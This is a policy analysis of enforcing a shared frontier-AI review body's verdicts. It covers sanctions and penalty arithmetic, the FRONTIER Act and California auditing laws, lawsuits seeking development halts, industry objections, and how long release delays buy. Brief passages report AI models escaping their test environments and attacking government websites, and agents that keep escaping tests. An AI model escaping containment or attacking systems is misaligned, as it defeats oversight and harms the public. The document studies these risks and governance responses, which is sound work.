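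A developer could also win approval with false evidence and then obey the verdict exactly. Under the bill, outside verifiers could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. They would have to report any important limit on their access, including a developer's refusal to cooperate. But they couldn't request logs from a data centre they didn't know existed.

### Who could punish a breach?

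No shared body for frontier AI has used any of the following sanctions, so the speeds are estimates.

| Sanction | Who could apply it | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The review body | Within a day | Customers, staff or investors have to care |
| Expulsion | The other members | Days or weeks, allowing for a hearing | The developer no longer has to follow the rules |
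| Contractual damages | The other members, through a court or arbitrator | Months or years | Members may struggle to prove their losses |
| Forfeited deposit | An independent panel and the bank holding the money | Days after a ruling | The developer may decide the lead is worth more |
| Insurance terms | Insurers | Usually at the next renewal | A rich developer can go without cover |
| Cloud conditions | The company supplying the computing power | Hours, if the contract allows it | Some developers own their data centres |
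| Government purchasing | Agencies that buy AI | At the next contract or renewal | The developer may have enough other customers |
| Penalties for deception | The FTC, state attorneys general and courts | Months or years | Open defiance may not deceive anyone |

Expulsion can backfire. The developer would lose access to shared warnings and tests, but the other members would no longer be able to see its work. FINRA can enforce its fines because a brokerage firm needs FINRA membership to do business, whereas an expelled AI developer could keep selling models. If the remaining members organised a boycott, they would face the competition-law problems described earlier.

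Members could sue for breach of contract, but to win damages they would have to show how much the breach had cost them. A rival that held back its own model might claim lost sales. People harmed by the released model usually couldn't claim under the contract, since they never signed it. A judge's order to withdraw the model would be more useful than damages, and members could ask for a temporary one within days. The developer might reply that the whole agreement violated competition law. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so uncertainty about whether joint review is legal also weakens the sanctions.

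The members wouldn't have to sue first if each developer deposited money with a bank. The bank would release the money if an independent panel found a breach, and the developer would have to sue to get it back. US courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is meant to punish and does not reasonably estimate the harm, so the members would need to justify the amount by the losses a breach would cause them. They might also scale deposits to revenue so that smaller developers could afford to join.

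Other sanctions depend on the developer needing something from an outsider. INPO's ratings can affect a nuclear plant's insurance, but AI developers have no comparable need for one industry insurer. Cloud providers have more immediate power because they can cut off a developer's computing. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services and also develop AI models, so a provider that cut off a developer might be punishing a rival or losing a valuable customer. Government agencies could refuse to buy models that failed a review. OpenAI included a purchasing condition in the federal framework it proposed in June, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that this depends on evaluation methods and assessors that don't yet exist.

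A developer that publicly promises to obey a board and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. This legal risk gives a developer a reason to announce that it is ignoring a verdict, which would at least let the other members respond.

### How large must the penalty be?

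To deter a developer from disobeying a verdict, the penalty must be larger than the gain from disobeying divided by the chance of detection. Suppose a board rejects a model and the developer would gain $500 million by releasing or using it anyway. If the board has a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the penalty must be more than $1 billion, because the expected penalty is only half the actual one.

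The $500 million might come from a six-week lead over competitors. If each extra week is worth the same amount, a 24-week lead is worth $2 billion. The penalty must then exceed these figures:

| Gain from the breach | 90% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection | 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $556 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |

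A public release would fall near the left of the table, while a short training run might fall near the right. A single fixed penalty would therefore be too small for secret breaches or unnecessarily large for open ones. A review body could instead impose a much larger penalty for a breach the developer concealed.

Stopping the developer quickly also reduces the penalty needed to deter a breach. If the developer lost the whole $500 million gain when caught, a penalty of more than $500 million would be enough at a 50% chance of detection. At a 10% chance, the required penalty would fall only from $5 billion to $4.5 billion, because the developer would usually escape detection and keep the gain.

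Mistaken accusations raise the penalty needed to make a developer obey. If the body wrongly punishes an honest developer 5% of the time, a developer that obeys still risks the penalty. The penalty then has to exceed the gain from disobeying divided by the difference between the chance of catching a breach and the chance of punishing an honest developer. That raises the minimum from $1 billion to about $1.1 billion at a 50% chance of detection, and from $5 billion to $10 billion at 10%. A body that rarely catches breaches can't make up for it with enormous fines unless it almost never punishes honest developers.

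All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the chance of detecting a breach. The calculation also assumes that a developer cares only about its average profit. Executives who fear prison or losing their staff may be more cautious, while a company close to failure may take a bad gamble because it has little to lose. Still, improving detection will usually be easier than persuading developers to accept the risk of a $20 billion penalty.

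### Could the law back a private body?

The Institute for Security and Technology distinguishes rules that reveal a failure, such as audits, from rules that decide what happens next. "Detection without a defined consequence does not bind," in its words. The US bills and laws of 2026 mostly help with detection, and none of these four makes a shared body's verdict binding:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
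|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House, which Trahan was rewriting | Would require outside verification and allow emergency government orders |
| California's SB 813 | Signed on 9 September | Sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September | Creates a state registry and standards for AI auditors |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Among the state frontier laws that the FRONTIER Act would make federal | Sets safety requirements similar to those in California's SB 53, according to OpenAI |

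The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed system. It would apply outside verification to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, and the process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the department and the developer, including any corrective actions it recommends.
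2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary with the verifier's opinion. It must also publish the report, with sensitive details removed.

A developer that withheld access, missed a deadline or misrepresented the findings could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not clearly require developers to carry out the recommendations. It mentions "corrective action obligations", and the department might try to create firmer duties in its rules, but the fines listed in the bill are mainly for failures of access and reporting. A developer could apparently avoid a fine by replying on time that it would do nothing and publishing the verifier's objection.

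Verifiers would have a reason to object. If a model they had approved turned out to be unsafe, they could lose their licence unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. King, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this approach because it lets verifiers judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, so the law doesn't have to set technical standards.

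The bill does allow a binding order in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could stop a developer from training, releasing or using a model, if necessary without warning. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violators could be fined $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer that gained $500 million by breaking an order would lose that gain only after 50 days of fines, so the prison term might be the stronger deterrent.

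Most of a review board's rejections would not justify such an order. In the invented case from earlier, Developer A failed because it couldn't prove that fewer than 0.5% of misuse attempts would succeed. That is a lack of evidence for safety, which is different from evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, identifies the same gap and wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

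The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would probably struggle to become a licensed verifier, because the bill requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry, and the Authority's three founders would presumably help pay for it. An independent verifier could provide some of the benefits of shared review by working for several developers, but each developer could still choose a different verifier.

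A developer could give a shared verdict some legal force by promising in its safety framework to obey it. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty nationwide. Disobeying the verdict would then arguably break the law. But the developer could change its framework first. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would only have to publish its reasons within 30 days after a major change. Members could close this loophole by agreeing to give six months' notice before withdrawing the promise. SB 53's fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million gain in the example.

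The FRONTIER Act could weaken other sources of pressure. It would make its emergency procedure the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, ruling out informal intervention on that ground. It would also bar states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

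The bill's prospects were uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. But by the end of November he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Like the proposed antitrust exemption, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

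California's two new laws are more modest. SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405's registry sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Together, the laws could make it easier to find a credible assessor and to show that a developer had broken its own framework. That evidence would be useful to a court or regulator, but it would not give them the power to hold back a model.

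OpenAI wants Congress to build on three state laws: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Its plan also includes annual outside audits, but government testers could not block a release. In June, Anthropic proposed something closer to binding review, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests. A shared body might supply some of the evidence, but the government would hold that power.

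### Can a court order developers to stop?

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued five developers in San Francisco Superior Court, trying to get a binding order without waiting for new legislation or an agreement between companies. Hayes, in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*, reports that they want a halt to new advanced models and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

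The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with the public's health or use of property. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on warnings from the companies' own leaders and on recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites. They argue that no other industry has the right to "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

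Private plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. This is probably why the nonprofits say AI incidents have forced them to divert staff and money from other projects. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where an association had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. The nonprofits would still have to prove that the companies' conduct was unlawful or unfair and that halting development was a suitable remedy. Halting all new advanced models would be much harder to justify than halting one model with a known defect.

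A court order would have two advantages over a private board's verdict. A company that disobeyed it could be held in contempt, and competition law would be much less of an obstacle because the five developers would not need to agree with each other to slow down. But a judge has no laboratory for testing models and would have to rely on experts chosen by the two sides or the court. The order also wouldn't cover developers outside the lawsuit.

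Courts could instead make outside review a condition of further work. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, as part of a lawsuit filed in June. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. The request was still pending when the nonprofits sued. In 2023, private plaintiffs had asked a federal court to freeze OpenAI's products until the company set up an independent council to approve their uses, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*.

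In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI. They want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. If the court agreed, someone would have to decide when OpenAI had met that condition, and the court could appoint independent experts to advise on the decision. Those experts would review only OpenAI's work, unless courts in the other cases appointed them too.

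Tom's Guide noted that, as of mid-November, the nonprofits' lawsuit had changed nothing for people using the companies' existing products. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. A temporary order could take effect long before a trial, but the nonprofits would first have to persuade a judge that the danger was too urgent to wait for one.

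## What happens if some developers stay outside?

A shared review body can restrain only the developers that join it or that the law places under it. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by themselves, and reportedly did not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta. No Chinese developer belonged to the working group, and neither did most makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

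These groups overlap, and few companies are outside all of them. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House Accord, but not the Paris call. In August it published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes them as the largest American open models.

Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, has its own coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It announced the alliance in July, days after the Hugging Face attack, to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), the alliance lists more than 100 companies, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. When a reporter asked whether members would really share information with rivals, Mark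 Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, conceded that some would always ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

### Why Meta, Nvidia and Cohere object

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win cases that deserved to fail, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, since widely available models would also help people find and fix flaws. He thinks the most dangerous outcome is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

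The comparison works best when attackers and defenders can use the same tool equally quickly. Biology may be different, because a virus can spread before anyone has made a vaccine. Zuckerberg would control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of medicines. He would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but a review body exists partly to prevent the first one.

In a post on 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg argued that competition already rewards safety: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also pointed to companies' legal liability and to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months over safety and security, without asking rivals to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).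 The delay is evidence that a company can hold back alone. But customers mainly punish a developer for harm to themselves. They have less reason to leave if its model helps someone attack a stranger, much as chemical companies had less reason to cut pollution than to prevent explosions in their own plants.

Zuckerberg seems open to some joint review. In his essay, he gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and check each release against them, and says an industry-wide version would be helpful. ETV Bharat reports a harder position, that no private or public body should govern AI safety, but his own essay is better evidence of what he might accept. A shared body would be more likely to recruit Meta if it judged each model against published criteria and made no agreement about pace.

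Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, wants companies to make these decisions alone. According to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, he said that if a company isn't confident that a product is safe, "then don't release it". Otherwise it should "run as fast as" it can, and "We don't need any new laws". His advice wouldn't stop a developer that is wrongly confident its product is safe, which is the problem behind the unilateralist's curse. Nvidia would also probably sell fewer chips if development slowed, but that interest doesn't prove Huang wrong, just as the leading developers' interest in keeping their lead doesn't prove them wrong.

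These objections have already affected SAFA's design. 李 relays a report that the White House's draft order for a public-private regulator stalled because Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, leaving SAFA without government backing.

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objects for nearly the opposite reason. He wants rules, but not ones written by a few Silicon Valley companies. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares the leaders' plans to the history of credit ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status, but it never published criteria for other firms to earn it. There were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites European carmakers, who sought an exemption from competition law in 1985, arguing that cars were so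 complex and critical to safety that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

The ratings example is a warning for SAFA, which might certify auditors. But a government agency created that barrier, so public control alone would not prevent another. In *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), Gomez says solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate them. After the G7 summit in June, he told Fortune (2026) that leaders and AI executives there largely agreed that democracies need to coordinate standards and regulation. A law that applied to everyone might therefore satisfy Gomez, but it would strengthen Huang's objection.

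### How much time does a delay buy?

When the leaders hold back a dangerous model, other people can prepare for it, for example by fixing the software flaws it would find. How long they have depends partly on how far behind the outsiders are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months. Neither estimate shows how good the outsiders' unreleased models are.

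Suppose that on 1 January the leaders finish a model that can break into well-defended networks, and that outsiders will have an equally capable one on 1 May whatever the leaders do. If the leaders delay release until 1 April, defenders get three months to prepare before anyone releases the capability. If the leaders delay release for a full year, defenders get only four months before the outsiders catch up, and the remaining eight months of delay don't keep the capability out of circulation.

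| Length of delay | Months before outsiders catch up (four-month lag) | Months after (four-month lag) | Months before outsiders catch up (seven-month lag) | Months after (seven-month lag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 months | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The later months of a delay could even do harm. Customers who wanted the capability would go to the outsiders, whose safeguards might be weaker, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. But a developer may need those months to fix its own model. If its agents keep escaping from tests, they remain dangerous even when a rival has built something similar.

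Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk, and he calls a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". If rivals are four months behind, a three-month delay would leave the leaders only one month ahead in released models. Zuckerberg accepts that taking more time may be safer when the lead is longer, so he and Amodei disagree partly about the size of the lead. Amodei thinks customers would lose less from waiting than they might expect. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him saying that companies use "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value that today's AI could provide.

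Defenders could also start earlier. Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government partly trained versions of their models, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. If officials received a useful version two months before training ended, a three-month delay would give them five months to prepare. This would work only if the partly trained model already had the dangerous skill, and the systems officials chose to protect would benefit more than others.

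### What if outsiders learn from the leaders?

The example assumes that outsiders would advance at the same speed whatever the leaders did. But they may learn a lot from the leaders' released models, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and says developers copy innovations within months.

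Suppose outsiders would need ten months to match the new model on their own, but only four months after its release if they can study it. They catch up on whichever date comes first:

| Length of delay | Outsiders catch up | Change from no delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 4 months | None |
| 3 months | After 7 months | 3 months later |
| 6 months | After 10 months | 6 months later |
| 12 months | After 10 months | 6 months later |

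A twelve-month delay now gives defenders ten months before the outsiders catch up. Each month of delay also holds the outsiders back by a month, until they could have built the model alone.

Without a delay, outsiders are four months behind in both examples, so researchers can't tell from a measured four-month lag how much a pause would achieve. They would need to see whether outsiders slow down when the leaders hold models back. One company's delay is a poor test because outsiders can learn from another leader's model. When OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra in September, anyone could still study the models that Anthropic and Google had on sale. This is an argument for joint delays, because if outsiders depend on copying, a single leader that releases its model can undo much of what the others achieve by waiting.

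During a delay, developers that rely on copying would have less to copy, which weakens Zuckerberg's fear that foreign developers would race ahead. His fear is better founded for developers that can reach the frontier independently. If the leaders delayed only public releases, they could keep using their best models internally and extend their lead. Zuckerberg considers that the most dangerous outcome, so a body that wanted Meta's support would also need rules for internal use.

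### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading developers want rules that would keep competitors out. The Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* predicts that industry-approved controls would give today's top companies "quasi-permanent status". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that the Vice President said it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when AI companies begged for regulation. Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging" expresses the same suspicion. But rules can favour large companies in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

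The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion article, argues that large firms can absorb fixed compliance costs more easily than new competitors. A $1 million audit would take 5% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $20 million, but only 0.005% if it were $20 billion.

A capability threshold would spare most small developers a full audit, because only those with dangerous models would need one. The others would pay for enough testing to show that their models fell below the threshold. Exempting companies with low revenue would be cheaper still, and the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside verification is partly based on revenue. But a revenue exemption could let a small company release a dangerous model without review, and distillation makes it more likely that small companies will have such models. A body could instead apply the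 capability threshold to everyone and charge fees in proportion to revenue.

Control over safety thresholds could matter more than cost. aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps set a threshold influences when its competitors can release their models. Suppose a body requires every developer to run a monitor that blocks misuse. A company that serves its model from its own computers can comply, but the maker of an open-weight model can't, because it doesn't control the computers that run the copies.

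That rule would shut out open-weight developers even if nobody intended it to. It might also be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. A fairer rule would let a developer choose how to prove that its model was safe. An open-weight developer could show, for example, that outside experts couldn't bring out the dangerous skill even by retraining the model. If the experts succeeded, the developer would have no good reason to call the rule protectionist.

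Public seats on the board and a right of appeal would make a biased threshold harder to adopt. When AI companies proposed a common system of standards at the G7, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept it, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Public members would need to outnumber the companies, because seemingly separate companies often share interests. aicentral notes that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon holds a valuable stake in Anthropic. If all four companies had a vote, they might not judge independently of one another.

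**Privileged access to models** is the hardest to separate from safety. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use its Mythos model to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. Members share technical information. According to aicentral, they also received exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said was far more capable than any public system. ProMarket's April warning about an alliance of large AI companies concerned this project. ProMarket also argued that AI companies had a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

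The safety case for Glasswing follows from the delay example. If a company holds back a model so that others can prepare, some of them need early access, and giving it to everyone would defeat the purpose. But a security company with Mythos could find flaws that its competitors would miss, and might win their customers. Anthropic itself chose the restriction and benefits from the relationships it creates. These concerns would also apply to a shared body that decided who could test withheld models.

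Such a body could admit any company that met published security requirements, limit the model's use to defence, and set an end date for exclusive access. It could also require members to report the flaws they find to the owners of the affected software, including non-members. Even open membership would have limits. Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation, which runs Nvidia's alliance, to vet them, and that some companies and countries might not be welcome. Applicants would therefore need a deadline for a decision and a reason for any rejection. Membership alone would not prove that a company was careful, as the 1918 flu test of DNA manufacturers showed.

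### How could outsiders tell the difference?

A rule can both make the public safer and help the companies that wrote it, so evidence that the leading companies gained customers would not settle the argument. A more useful test is whether the body would have made the same decision about a founding member's model.

| Possible advantage for leaders | Evidence that a rule protects the public | Evidence that it protects the leaders |
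|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Companies pay more for tests that find serious dangers | Small firms pay for paperwork that uncovers no dangers |
| Control over thresholds | Models above the threshold cause more harm in tests or real incidents | The threshold moves when a rival is about to pass it, with no new evidence of danger |
| Privileged access | Members fix many flaws, including in non-members' systems, and access opens on schedule | Members use the model to build products, and the end date keeps moving |

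Suppose a board rejects two of 20 models from its founders and eight of 20 from other companies. The board may have treated the outsiders unfairly, or the outsiders' safeguards may have been worse. The board could ask independent evaluators to judge the same evidence with the companies' names removed. If the gap disappeared, favouritism would be a likely explanation. But there are so few frontier developers that collecting 40 cases could take years, and evaluators might recognise a famous model anyway. Internal messages about why a company supported a threshold could be stronger evidence, if a court or regulator could get them.

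The leaders' willingness to delay their own models is also evidence of how sincere their concern is. TechRadar noted in September that none of the companies supporting Amodei's plan had named a model it would delay because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced delays, which makes it harder to dismiss the leaders' concern as marketing, but each company decided on its own. A shared body would face a harder test of fairness if a founding company's model failed its review while an outsider's passed.
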